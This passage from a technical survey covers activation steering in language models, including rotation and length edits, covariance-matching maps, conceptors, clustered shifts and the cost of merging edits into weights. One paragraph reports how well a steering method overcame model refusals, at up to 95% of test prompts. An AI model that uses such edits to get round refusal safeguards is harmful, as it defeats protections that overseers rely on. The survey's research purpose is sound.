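Restoring the length after a fixed shift, however, changed little at any strength. This is puzzling because a strong fixed shift also lengthens most activations. The attention sinks may explain it. Their activations are very long, so a fixed shift hardly turns them, whereas the edits with a target score turn every activation to that score. If turning the sinks causes much of the damage, length may matter only once that damage has occurred. Rotation by a fixed angle fits this explanation, because it also turns the sinks and had much higher perplexity at strong settings than the length-restored shift, although both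 edits keep the length. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the difference more generally to how the turning is distributed across tokens, and did not test the sinks separately.

They also checked whether the rest of the activation should keep its direction. In a small set of runs, they held the length and concept score fixed and turned the perpendicular part by 0.2 radians (about 11°), which raised perplexity by about another 22%. A rotation can therefore reach the right score and still do avoidable harm if it disturbs the rest of the activation.

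### How extra length affects later layers

Because RMSNorm(βh) = RMSNorm(h), Vu and Nguyen argue that RMSNorm makes any earlier edit effectively norm-preserving. That is true of what the next layer reads, but the residual stream still carries βh forward. If the layer then writes w, the stream becomes

βh + w = β(h + w/β).

The next normalisation removes the β outside the brackets, so the next read is the same as if the layer had written w/β. The same happens at every later layer and at the final normalisation before the model predicts a token. Scaling the whole activation by β is therefore equivalent to dividing everything that later layers write by β, even if β differs between tokens.

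In the earlier example, rotation alone gave (3, 4), while rotation with β = 1.2 gave (3.6, 4.8). If the next layer adds (2, −1) to each, the first activation becomes (5, 3), a turn of 22°, and the second becomes (5.6, 3.8), a turn of 19°. With a very large β, later layers would have almost no influence, and the model would predict the next token almost directly from the edited activation.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes the same effect in training, where a growing residual stream makes it harder for later layers to change the representation. According to *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025), a layer must write a vector about as long as the stream to overwrite it. If 60 earlier layers have each written an independent random vector of length 1, the stream's length is about √60, or 7.7, and the next layer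 must write a vector about that long. During training, layers can learn to write larger outputs as the stream grows. They can't do this when someone lengthens an activation at run time, because normalisation removes the change in length from their input.

This may explain why lengthening helps after a strong rotation. Later layers receive unusual inputs and may produce unhelpful outputs, so weakening those outputs would limit the damage. In Llama 3.1 70B, most of the effect may come from the last few layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the other layers in the second half of that model add little to the residual stream relative to its size. The equivalence between lengthening the activation and weakening later layers' outputs follows from the architecture, but its role in preserving fluency is a conjecture that Aparin and Gaintseva did not test.

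Their own hypothesis is that length gives a token capacity to represent information. A strong rotation at fixed length leaves less room for everything except the concept, and extra length restores some of it. In the example, rotation shrinks the perpendicular part from 4.8 to 4, and scaling by β = 1.2 brings it back to 4.8. But scaling enlarges the concept's component by the same factor, so the next layer still reads the same mixture. Any benefit must come from how well that mixture persists as later layers add to the activation, so the two explanations are compatible.

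### When keeping the length is the better choice

The strongest reason to keep the activation's length applies to edits made after normalisation, because nothing then rescales the vector before it reaches the layer's matrices. Vu and Nguyen, for example, rotate the normalised copy that a layer reads, not the residual stream itself. In a standard attention head without bias terms, making every token's copy 1.2 times as long multiplies both the queries and the keys by 1.2. The attention scores then grow by a factor of 1.44, which concentrates attention on fewer tokens. A rotation avoids this side effect because it preserves length.

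The evidence for keeping the length is weaker for edits to the residual stream. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) compared a length-preserving edit for safety with a matched additive version, and the length-preserving edit scored higher. This could be because it turns the activation further. If both edits take a step as long as the activation itself, the length-preserving edit moves along an arc of the sphere and turns the activation by 57°, while the additive version moves along a tangent and turns it by 45°. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, perplexity in Gemma 2 2B fell from about 82 to 30 when the experimenters restored the norm, capped the concept's component and penalised repeated words. They made all three changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much restoring the norm contributed.

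For weak edits, keeping the length is a sensible default because it has almost no downside and leaves one less setting to tune. If a behaviour needs a concept score of around 0.5, β = 1.1 and 1.2 are also worth trying. The best factor may differ at other depths, because the extra length from an earlier edit weakens more layers. Aparin and Gaintseva tested only one depth per model and three kinds of concept, and they computed every direction from a difference of means. Because Gemma's norms vary so much, an edit there should preserve or multiply each activation's own length instead of setting them all to a common value.

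## Matching mean and covariance with a full affine map

A shift can give one group of activations the same mean as another, but it leaves the group's covariance unchanged. A full affine map can match both. The map that does this while moving the activations least has a formula that uses only the two means and covariances, so the activations don't have to be paired.

### Deriving the map

Let the first group have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and the second μ₂ and Σ₂. The edit

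h → W(h − μ₁) + μ₂

matches the means whatever W is. It changes the first group's covariance to WΣ₁Wᵀ, so we need WΣ₁Wᵀ = Σ₂. Many matrices satisfy this. If both covariances equal I, for example, every rotation does. To choose one, we minimise the average squared movement, which expands to

|μ₂ − μ₁|² + tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂ − 2 tr(WΣ₁).

Only the last term depends on W, so we want tr(WΣ₁) to be as large as possible. Let Σ^(1/2) be the square root of Σ, the symmetric matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself and never reverses a direction. The solution takes three steps:

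1. Define B = Σ₁^(1/2)WΣ₁^(1/2). Then tr(WΣ₁) = tr B, and the condition on W becomes BBᵀ = M, where M = Σ₁^(1/2)Σ₂Σ₁^(1/2).
2. The matrices that satisfy this are B = M^(1/2)Q, where Q is any rotation or reflection. As in the Procrustes problem, the trace is largest when Q = I.
3. So B = M^(1/2), and undoing the first step gives

W = Σ₁^(−1/2)(Σ₁^(1/2)Σ₂Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2)Σ₁^(−1/2).

Singh and colleagues call this edit MiMiC, short for "minimally modified counterfactuals", and apply it only to the first group, as in their mean-matching theorem. Any Q satisfies the covariance condition, so that condition alone doesn't determine W, although their proof concludes that it does. Their formula does give the least movement. It also requires Σ₁ to be invertible, which takes more than d activations.

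### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the first group consists of (5, 3), (5, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1). Its mean is (3, 2), and its covariance Σ₁ has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). Let the target have mean (8, 5) and covariance Σ₂ with rows (4.25, 2.5) and (2.5, 2). Then M has rows (17, 5) and (5, 2).

The square root of a 2 × 2 matrix M is (M + sI)/t, where s = √(det M) and t = √(tr M + 2s). Here s = 3 and t = 5, so M^(1/2) has rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), and W has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).

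| Before | After the shift | After the full map |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | (10, 6) | (10.5, 7) |
| (5, 1) | (10, 4) | (9.5, 5) |
| (1, 3) | (6, 6) | (6.5, 5) |
| (1, 1) | (6, 4) | (5.5, 3) |

The shift and the full map both produce the target mean, but only the full map produces the target covariance. The average squared movement is 34 for the shift and 35.25 for the full map. Using −W instead of W would also match the mean and covariance, but the average squared movement would be 55.25.

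This W multiplies distances from the mean by 1.5 along the direction (1, 1) and by 0.5 along (1, −1). The formula always gives a map that stretches or shrinks along perpendicular axes. Such a map can turn individual activations about the mean, but only by less than 90°, and it never rotates the group as a whole.

So the formula can't recover a rotation, even when one relates the two groups. If Σ₁ has variances 4 and 1 along the two axes and a 90° rotation swaps them, the formula halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. It moves an activation at (2, 1) from the mean to (1, 2), while the rotation would move it to (−1, 2). If weekdays are spaced evenly around a circle, moving each day forward by two leaves the mean and covariance unchanged, so the formula gives W = I and the edit does nothing. Recovering these rotations requires paired activations and the Procrustes fit.

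### The link to optimal transport

Optimal transport studies how to move one distribution onto another while moving points as little as possible, measured here by average squared distance. The best map usually has no simple formula. Gaussian distributions are an exception because their mean and covariance determine them completely. Knott and Smith showed in 1984 that the best map from one Gaussian to another is the affine map above, so a more complicated map would not improve on it.

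*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to identify when a shift is enough. If both groups have covariance Σ, then M = Σ², its square root is Σ, and W = Σ^(−1/2)ΣΣ^(−1/2) = I, so the best map is the difference-of-means shift. If each group spreads equally in all directions, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, W scales distances from the mean by σ₂/σ₁.

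Real activations need not be Gaussian. The formula still matches their mean and covariance, but not the finer shape of their distribution. If the first group forms one cluster and the second forms two, the edited group will still be a single cluster, stretched to the second group's overall width.

### Bias and toxicity in older models

Singh and colleagues tested the map in 2024 on models that are old or small by today's standards. Their first experiment, like the LEACE test on short biographies, used a linear classifier to predict a person's profession, in this case from 28 options. They mapped the last-layer representations of men's biographies onto those of women's biographies, then trained a new classifier. For Llama 2, they reduced the representations to 768 dimensions. The table shows the typical gender gap in how often the classifier recognised a profession correctly, with its overall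 accuracy in brackets.

| Model | No edit | Mean matched | Mean and covariance matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.093 (78.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.070 (66.0%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 (78.6%) | 0.139 (79.7%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

Matching the covariance as well cut the gap by about 40% in BERT and Llama 2 and by 58% in GPT-2, and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Mean matching alone had achieved little in BERT and Llama 2. LEACE did about as well as mean matching in all three models.

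A likely reason is that a linear classifier compares a score with a threshold, so its decisions depend on the spread of the scores as well as their mean. If men and women both have a mean score of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for men and 2 for women, a threshold of 2 accepts about 2% of men and 16% of women.

Singh and colleagues also prove that after the full map, activations are on average as far from others in their own group as from those in the other group. This also holds without a full map whenever the two groups have the same mean and total variance, which can be achieved by shifting the first group and scaling it about its mean. The experiment tested a stricter property, the share of each biography's 128 nearest neighbours that had the same gender. After the full map, this share was about 52%, roughly chance level. Matching only the means was less effective.

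Covariance matching added nothing in a second experiment, where the researchers predicted the sentiment of tweets in African-American and Standard American English from Llama 2 7B activations. They varied the share of African-American English tweets that were positive, so that dialect predicted sentiment increasingly well. The table shows the gap between dialects, again with accuracy in brackets.

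| Positive share | No edit | Mean matched | Mean and covariance matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 (84.5%) | 0.047 (84.5%) | 0.048 (83.8%) |
| 80% | 0.134 (88.1%) | 0.021 (73.6%) | 0.041 (73.4%) |
| 95% | 0.193 (90.7%) | 0.069 (64.7%) | 0.086 (64.7%) |

Mean matching left the smaller gap at seven of the ten levels tested and was never less accurate. The two dialects may have had similar covariances, in which case the full map would add little except estimation error. Both edits reduced accuracy when dialect and sentiment were strongly linked, because removing one also removed much of the information about the other.

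The third experiment, the toxicity test on GPT-2 large mentioned earlier, compared the shift with the full map. The researchers fitted both edits to the last token of toxic and harmless sentences, then applied them at every step of generation.

| Edit | Applied to | Probability of toxic output | Perplexity of output | Perplexity on encyclopedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
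| Shift | Toxic activations | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Shift | All activations | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| Full map | Toxic activations | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Full map | All activations | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

When applied to toxic activations, the full map prevented more toxicity than the shift, with some loss of fluency. It matched a version of GPT-2 trained further on harmless text, but the best method compared, which also needs extra training, reached 0.02. Singh and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between activations at sentence endings and those at individual generation steps limited their edits.

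Applying the full map to all activations more than doubled perplexity on ordinary articles. Harmless activations already have the target covariance, so the map stretches them a second time. In the two-dimensional example, it would send a target activation whose offset from the mean is (2.5, 2) to (3.5, 3.25). A shift also moves harmless activations, but it doesn't distort them. A full map therefore depends much more than a shift on a reliable rule for choosing which activations to edit.

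### Conceptors

A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the directions in which a set of activations is large and shrinks the rest. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, record activations while a model performs a task, average hhᵀ over them to get a matrix R, and compute

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

The setting α is called the aperture. The edit is h → βCh, where β sets the overall strength. If the activations have an average squared size of λ along one of R's principal directions, C multiplies the component in that direction by λ/(λ + α⁻²). With α = 0.1, the value that worked best in the experiments, components with λ = 900, 100 and 1 keep 90%, 50% and 1% of their size. A conceptor is therefore a soft version of an ordinary projection, which keeps each component entirely or removes it.

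Like the W that matches covariances, C is symmetric and contains no rotation. But C depends only on the target activations, and it doesn't give the edited activations the target covariance. R also includes the mean, which can dominate. Suppose the target activations average (10, 0) with a variance of 1 in each coordinate. With α = 0.1, C multiplies the first coordinate by about 0.5 and the second by about 0.01, so (5, 5) becomes about (2.5, 0.05), which is almost parallel to the mean.

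Postmus and Abreu compared conceptors with added vectors on tasks that Todd and colleagues used for function vectors. The table shows the percentage of answers GPT-J got right.

| Task | Addition | Mean-centred addition | Conceptor | Mean-centred conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5 | 31.2 | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| Country to capital | 32.0 | 63.9 | 81.6 | 85.3 |
| English to French | 18.9 | 34.3 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
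| Present to past tense | 69.7 | 83.3 | 91.6 | 91.9 |
| Capitalise a word | 93.2 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 96.3 |

The method in the first column is a weak baseline because it adds the task's raw average activation, much of which is unrelated to the task. Mean-centring first subtracts a general average, which brings it closer to a difference of means. Conceptors still beat it by 21 points on antonyms. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, since the table gives each method's best result over all layers and settings, and conceptors have two settings to tune, while addition has one. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the matrix and how much from removing the old activation. Replacing the activation with the task's mean would be a useful control.

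The formula (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹ combines the conceptors for two tasks, keeping mainly the directions that both keep. If each keeps 50% of a component, the combination keeps a third, and if one keeps 90% and the other 1%, it keeps about 1%. On three combined tasks, the combined conceptor worked better than the average of the two steering vectors.

### Newer evidence on conceptors

Two papers from 2026 give a more mixed picture. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted each conceptor to both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment. On 500 new prompts, they measured how often the edited model's answer scored higher on the concept than the original answer. The table gives these win rates in per cent.

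| Concept | Gemma 2 2B, conceptor | Gemma 2 2B, best addition | Gemma 2 9B, conceptor | Gemma 2 9B, best addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 68 | 56 | 72 | 61 |
| Political leaning | 53 | 50 | 60 | 51 |
| Depression | 54 | 50 | 57 | 55 |

The gains for sentiment are clear, but with 500 prompts, differences of 2 to 4 points could easily be due to chance. The added vectors were also averages over both ends of the concept, whereas the vectors in Contrastive Activation Addition point from one end to the other. The results therefore don't show that a conceptor beats the usual steering vector.

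The paper also reports how often steering produced degenerate outputs, such as long repetitive text. Conceptor edits that mixed the original activation with the filtered one produced them in 13% of settings, compared with 30% and 58% for the two kinds of addition. Replacing the activation entirely usually steered better but produced degenerate text in 38% of settings.

A conceptor multiplies what is already there, so like any scaling it can't introduce a missing component. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that a conceptor can achieve anything an added vector can, because the directions it keeps include more than 95% of the difference of means for sentiment in Gemma, but keeping a direction doesn't add a component along it. In a multiple-choice test, the political conceptor raised the average probability of left-leaning answers from 0.64 to 0.80, strengthening a preference the model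 already had.

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, studied the opposite use, in which the edit suppresses a trait by shrinking its main directions:

h → m + β(I − C)(h − m),

where m is the mean activation with the trait. They used α = 0.05 and β = 2, settings taken from the GPT-J work, in three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The largest factor in any C was 0.17, so the least stretched direction still grew by 2 × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 1.66. An edit meant to shrink the trait's directions actually lengthened every direction.

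Razdan and Balamurugan then removed C and kept everything else, which leaves h → m + 2(h − m). Across four traits, 285 of 480 response pairs differed in wording, but the average difference in trait strength was at most about 5 points out of 100, and every confidence interval included zero. Most of the edit's effect could therefore come from moving activations away from the mean. The matrix matters more at larger apertures, but they did not test behaviour there.

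The GPT-J results still hold. Removing C from Postmus and Abreu's edit leaves βh, which contains no information about the task, so the matrix must produce the effect in that case. But the newer result shows that a good score for an edit with several parts is not evidence that each part contributes.

### Fitting the matrix to pairs

When each starting activation has its own target, regression can fit W directly and, unlike covariance matching, can find a rotation. With few pairs, however, ordinary regression fits noise. Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalising large entries in W. If the columns of X and Y hold the starting and target activations after subtracting their means, the solution is

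W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The inverse divides by the spread of the starting activations in each direction, so a weak penalty can produce huge coefficients where there is little spread.

For example, suppose the starting activations in 100 pairs have a standard deviation of 0.1 along some direction, and an unrelated target coordinate has a standard deviation of 2. The fitted coefficient will typically be about 2 in size by chance alone, so a new activation 1 unit out in that direction would be moved about 2 units by noise in the fit. Setting λ = 100 reduces the coefficient to about 0.02. In a direction with a standard deviation of 10 and a true coefficient of 1, the same penalty lowers the coefficient only to 0.99.

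At the opposite extreme, where the penalty is very strong, W becomes proportional to YXᵀ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that removing the scaling from this matrix gives the Procrustes rotation. The study used ridge maps to carry steering vectors from one model to another. Cross-validation on held-out data selected large values of the penalty λ, and the rotation alone kept 85% of the ridge map's effect.

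In the earlier example with three fitting pairs, the full affine map had an error of 2.50 on held-out pairs. A ridge penalty of λ = 2 lowers this to 1.41, still far above the rotation's 0.18. The penalty reduces the error caused by noise, but it doesn't restrict the fit to maps that preserve lengths, as the right map does.

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) first reduces activations to a small number p of principal directions, such as 50, which leaves 2,500 entries to fit. It sets λ to 1% of the average diagonal entry of XXᵀ, without cross-validation. A penalty this small mainly affects directions with far less spread than average. In the three-pair example, the rule gives λ = 0.04 and an error of 2.41, almost as bad as with no penalty. Cross-validation is therefore safer when pairs are scarce or noisy.

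For steering, it also helps to shrink W towards the identity matrix I. Ordinary ridge regression shrinks W towards zero, which moves every activation towards the target mean. Regressing y − x on x and adding I to the result avoids this. A strong penalty then gives a plain shift, and W differs from I only as far as the data support.

### Separate shifts for separate clusters

A single affine map can still fail if a concept takes different forms in different contexts. Suppose activations form three clusters on a line, at 0, 10 and 20, and the right edit moves them to 2, 8 and 22. The affine map with the smallest average squared error adds 0.67 to everything, which moves the middle cluster the wrong way. In a high-dimensional space, an affine map could send a few clusters to any chosen targets if their centres don't lie on a common line or plane. But we can't tell from the overall mean and covariance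 which cluster should go where.

The method from Abdullaev and colleagues, called CHaRS, gives each cluster its own shift:

1. Divide the starting activations and the target activations into clusters, and compute the centre of each.
2. Match starting clusters to target clusters by optimal transport, allowing one cluster to have several partial matches.
3. For each match, compute the vector from the starting centre to the target centre.
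4. Add to each new activation a weighted average of these vectors, giving more weight to those whose starting centre is nearby.

Each cluster keeps its own covariance, but the edit as a whole is no longer affine because the weights depend on the activation. The researchers compared this edit with Linear-AcT, which fits an affine map at each layer, using prompts that tend to produce toxic text. A language model judged the outputs.

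| Model | Toxic outputs: no edit | Linear-AcT | CHaRS | Perplexity on Wikipedia: no edit | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 14.4 | 14.6 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 7.7% | 4.8% | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.3% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 10.1 | 10.4 | 10.6 |

CHaRS reduced toxicity further in all three models, but it also raised perplexity more, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger edit.

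In tests of how often an edit overcame refusals, CHaRS beat a single shift by 1 to 7 percentage points across seven models. With only 104 test prompts, the smallest gain amounts to one prompt. The result also varied unpredictably with the number of clusters and depended on how the clusters were matched. With five clusters in Qwen2.5 7B, the edit succeeded on 95% of prompts with optimal transport, 77% when each cluster was matched to its nearest target, and 42% when every match had equal weight, compared with 91% for a single shift. Giving each cluster its own variances did not improve results further, possibly because there were too few activations to estimate them.

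### Directions that vary continuously

A steering vector field avoids clusters by computing a direction at every point. Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, train a small neural network f to score how strongly an activation shows a concept. The edit moves the activation in the direction that raises the score fastest:

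h → h + α∇f(h),

where ∇f(h) is the gradient of f at h. If f is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and the edit is a shift. If f is quadratic, the gradient is an affine function of h, and so is the edit. A more complex f allows the direction to change in ways that no affine map can reproduce.

In a simple test on Llama 2 7B Chat, Li and colleagues moved each activation towards the average of its 64 nearest neighbours among activations with the target behaviour. For two behaviours that were already easy to steer, this raised accuracy more than a fixed vector of the same length. For narcissism, which is hard to steer, it had little effect. Their full method therefore edits several layers, with one scoring function for all of them. The table compares it with fixed vectors from the difference of means at several layers and from BiPO, which trains the vector on pairs of preferred and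 rejected answers.

| Test on Llama 2 7B Chat | No edit | Difference of means | BiPO | Vector field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 52.0% | 64.3% | 59.9% | 87.2% |
| Score for generated text, out of 5 | 2.20 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 2.86 |

The vector field was far better on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy on narcissism rose from 50.2% to 90.2%. In generated text, however, BiPO came within 0.04 points of it, so a better fixed vector gave nearly all of the gain. For generated text, a poor result with a difference-of-means vector is therefore not enough reason to adopt a vector field.

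The learned curves from Butt and colleagues also vary the direction, and they suit concepts with a natural order. In an image model, a curve fitted to five ordered stages of an attribute scored 0.170 on the match between changes in the image and changes in the description, while a straight direction fitted to the same examples scored 0.108. The curve also lowered a standard measure of the distance between edited and reference images from 47.9 to 28.6. When Butt and colleagues left out the later stages of an attribute, the curve still predicted them better than the straight direction did.

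This approach needs examples of the intermediate stages. An image model can generate these on request, but the experiments on the weekday ring suggest that a language model's concepts may not have such stages.

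## What full-rank maps cost, and low-rank substitutes

A full affine map needs a d × d matrix, while a shift needs only d numbers. The extra arithmetic is modest even in large models. The larger burdens are collecting enough data to estimate the matrix and storing a separate matrix for every behaviour. Low-rank edits avoid most of this data collection and storage.

### Storage and arithmetic

Multiplying an activation by a d × d matrix takes d² multiplications and about as many additions. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 140 billion for a 70-billion-parameter model. The table compares these operation counts for typical models with d = 4,096 and d = 8,192.

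| | 8 billion parameters, 32 layers | 70 billion parameters, 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an activation, d | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Numbers in a matrix | 16.8 million | 67.1 million |
| Size of a matrix at 16 bits | 34 MB | 134 MB |
| Operations per token | 34 million | 134 million |
| Extra work, one layer | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Extra work, every layer | 7% | 8% |

Postmus and Abreu count 32 bits per number, so they give 67 MB and 268 MB for conceptors of these sizes. A steering vector with d = 8,192 takes 16 KB at 16 bits per number.

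Wu (2025) argues in *On representation steering* that researchers should count the resources steering uses, instead of assuming they are few, and compare them with what a prompt uses. A prompt uses memory because the model stores keys and values for each token at every layer, which comes to 262,144 numbers per token in Llama 2 7B. A full matrix at one layer therefore takes as much memory as 64 tokens of prompt, or about a short paragraph of instructions. A steering vector takes 1/64 as much memory as a single token.

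### Fitting the matrix

Computing a conceptor or a covariance-matching map takes a number of operations proportional to d³, which is about 550 billion for d = 8,192. A 70-billion-parameter model uses about that many operations to process four tokens. Even if the matrix square roots and inverses multiply the total by 30, the fit takes no more arithmetic than running the model on about 120 tokens.

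Fitting a full-rank map requires a lot of data. The estimated covariance is invertible only with more than d independent activations, so at least 8,193 for d = 8,192. Neighbouring tokens in one text are not independent, so this means thousands of separate texts. That minimum also gives a very poor estimate. Even with ten times as many samples as dimensions, if the true variance is 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.47 to 1.73. If the target variance is also 1, the right map is the identity, but the fitted one would shrink some directions by 24% and stretch others by 46%. Reaching even this accuracy takes 81,920 texts, or about 8 million tokens if each text has 100.

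Singh and colleagues used a smaller matrix for Llama 2 7B by keeping only the 768 directions in which the activations varied most. This matrix has 590,000 entries instead of 16.8 million, and 769 samples can be enough to make the covariance invertible. Their classifier took the reduced vectors as input. To steer a running model in the same way, we would have to add the change in those 768 directions back to the full activation and leave the other 3,328 directions unchanged, which is a low-rank edit with r = 768.

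The conceptors in GPT-J were also low-rank, although Postmus and Abreu describe them as full matrices. They fitted each conceptor to activations from 100 prompts, so its matrix C has a rank of at most 100. Storing 100 directions and a factor for each takes about 410,000 numbers, 2.4% of the full matrix, and gives exactly the same edit. Because of this rank limit, every conceptor without mean-centring set at least 3,996 of the 4,096 dimensions to zero.

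### Serving many edits at once

Each behaviour needs its own matrix. Fifty behaviours at one layer take 6.7 GB when d = 8,192, compared with 0.8 MB for fifty steering vectors.

The problem is worse when a server processes many requests together. Normally, the processor reads each weight once and uses it for the whole batch. If 32 requests each need a different matrix at all 80 layers, it must read 344 GB of steering matrices for every new token, more than twice the 140 GB of model weights. Steering vectors for the same batch take up only 42 MB. Postmus and Abreu acknowledge that switching edits on and off matters for batches larger than one, but they don't estimate the overhead.

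### Merging an edit into the weights

We could avoid the extra computation by building the edit into the model's existing weights. This is easy for a shift, because a steering vector acts as a change to a layer's bias. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, for example, treats its steering vectors as a bias on a feed-forward block's output.

Similarly, Postmus and Abreu suggest multiplying the conceptor C into the next layer's query, key and value matrices, which removes the extra computation at run time. Their experiments tested a different edit, which replaced the residual stream h with βCh. The merged version changes only the input to one attention block, and the skip connection still carries the unedited h around that block to everything that follows.

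Suppose h = (3, 4) and the edit removes the first coordinate. If attention then writes (1, 1), the stream should become (0, 4) + (1, 1) = (1, 5). In the merged version it becomes (3, 4) + (1, 1) = (4, 5), so the 3 that the edit should have removed still reaches the next block.

Normalisation causes a second mismatch. With all gains at 1, RMSNorm turns the edited activation (0, 4) into (0, 1.41). The merged version normalises before applying the edit, which gives (0, 1.13). Attention therefore receives a different input even if we ignore the skip connection.

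As described earlier, a matrix merges exactly into a layer's weights if it is applied to the layer's normalised input, or to the layer's output before it joins the stream. But neither edit changes what the skip connection carries.

### Why rotations can be merged exactly

A rotation R of the residual stream is an exception. It preserves length, so RMSNorm divides by the same number with or without it:

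RMSNorm(Rx) = R · RMSNorm(x).

The gains would prevent this because they multiply each coordinate by a different number. We can first multiply the gains into the next matrix, which avoids the problem and leaves the model's output unchanged.

Suppose we want to rotate the stream at some layer. Instead of computing the rotated stream Rx, the model can keep x and use adjusted weights from that point on:

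1. A later block should read RMSNorm(Rx), which equals R · RMSNorm(x). So we replace its input matrix M with MR.
2. The block should add its output o to Rx. Since Rx + o = R(x + Rᵀo), we replace its output matrix O with RᵀO, and multiply any output bias by Rᵀ.
3. The final matrix, which turns the last activation into token predictions, also reads Rx, so we multiply it by R as in step 1.

This gives exactly the rotated model, with no extra computation. To rotate about the mean instead of the origin, we also need a constant b. Because Rh + b = R(h + Rᵀb), we can add Rᵀb to the last output before the edit. We can merge rotations at several layers in the same way by multiplying them together as we go.

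This adapts a theorem that *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves for a different purpose. *SliceGPT* rotates the embeddings and every later weight matrix, so the rotations cancel and the model's output stays the same. Steering leaves the weights before the edit alone, so the rotation changes the output. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) compresses a model with different rotations at different layers, and must modify the skip connections to keep the output unchanged. A steering edit deliberately omits that modification.

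Ashkboos, Mohtashami and others applied the theorem in *QuaRot* (2024). Some coordinates of an activation have far larger values than the rest, which makes activations hard to store at low precision. Rotating the whole model spreads these values over all coordinates. After rotation, the 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B kept 99% of the original model's accuracy on standard tasks. Anyone steering a rotated model must rotate the steering vectors too, because the activations no longer use the original coordinates.

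A general matrix W can't be merged like this, because it changes different activations' lengths by different factors. Doubling the first coordinate takes (3, 4) to (6, 4) and (4, 3) to (8, 3). Both start with length 5, but their new lengths are 7.2 and 8.5, so RMSNorm divides them by different amounts, and no fixed matrix can correct for that. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) finds the same restriction when studying which weights an attacker can recover. Any invertible matrix can be absorbed into a network without normalisation and leave its output unchanged, but if the network has normalisation, the matrix must be orthogonal (a rotation, or a rotation combined with a reflection). *DOTResize* (2025) avoids this problem by splitting an invertible matrix into an orthogonal part and a triangular part, and passing only the orthogonal part through the normalisation.

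Scaling the whole activation by k also merges exactly, because it is equivalent to dividing all later outputs by k. The table shows which edits merge.

| Edit | Exact merge? | Weights to change |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the stream | Yes | One output bias |
| Any matrix on a normalised input | Yes | The matrices that read it |
| Any matrix on a layer's output | Yes | One output matrix and its bias |
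| Rotation, reflection or uniform scaling of the stream | Yes | All later layers |
| Any other matrix on the stream | No | – |

Models that use LayerNorm need extra care, as does Gemma 2. LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean singles out one direction (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026), so rotations don't pass through it. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the subtraction into the preceding weights, but we would then have to fit the rotation to the converted model's activations. Gemma 2 also normalises each block's output and applies gains to it before adding it to the stream. Those gains come between Rᵀ and the output matrix, so step 2 fails.

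Even when merging is exact, it is often the worse choice. Merging a rotation halfway through a 70-billion-parameter model changes about half the weights, so each behaviour needs another 70 GB. Running the matrix separately takes 134 MB and 0.1% more arithmetic. Merging makes sense for one permanent edit to every token, but not if users need to switch the edit off, change its strength, or leave some tokens alone, such as the attention sinks.

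### Diagonal scaling and products of reflections

The simplest matrix with few parameters is diagonal. It multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, so together with a shift it needs only 2d numbers. *First-Order Steering* (2026) describes Linear-AcT as a map of this kind, which aligns the distribution of each coordinate separately. The comparison with CHaRS in the previous section therefore tested diagonal matrices and provides little evidence about full ones.

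A diagonal matrix can match the variance of every coordinate but can't create a correlation between two of them. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the first group had variances 4 and 1 and no correlation. The target had variances 4.25 and 2 and a covariance of 2.5. Multiplying the coordinates by 1.03 and 1.41 gives the right variances, but the covariance stays at zero.

The effect of a diagonal edit also depends on the coordinate system. *QuaRot* rotates a whole model without changing its output, but a diagonal edit to the rotated activations differs from the same edit to the original ones.

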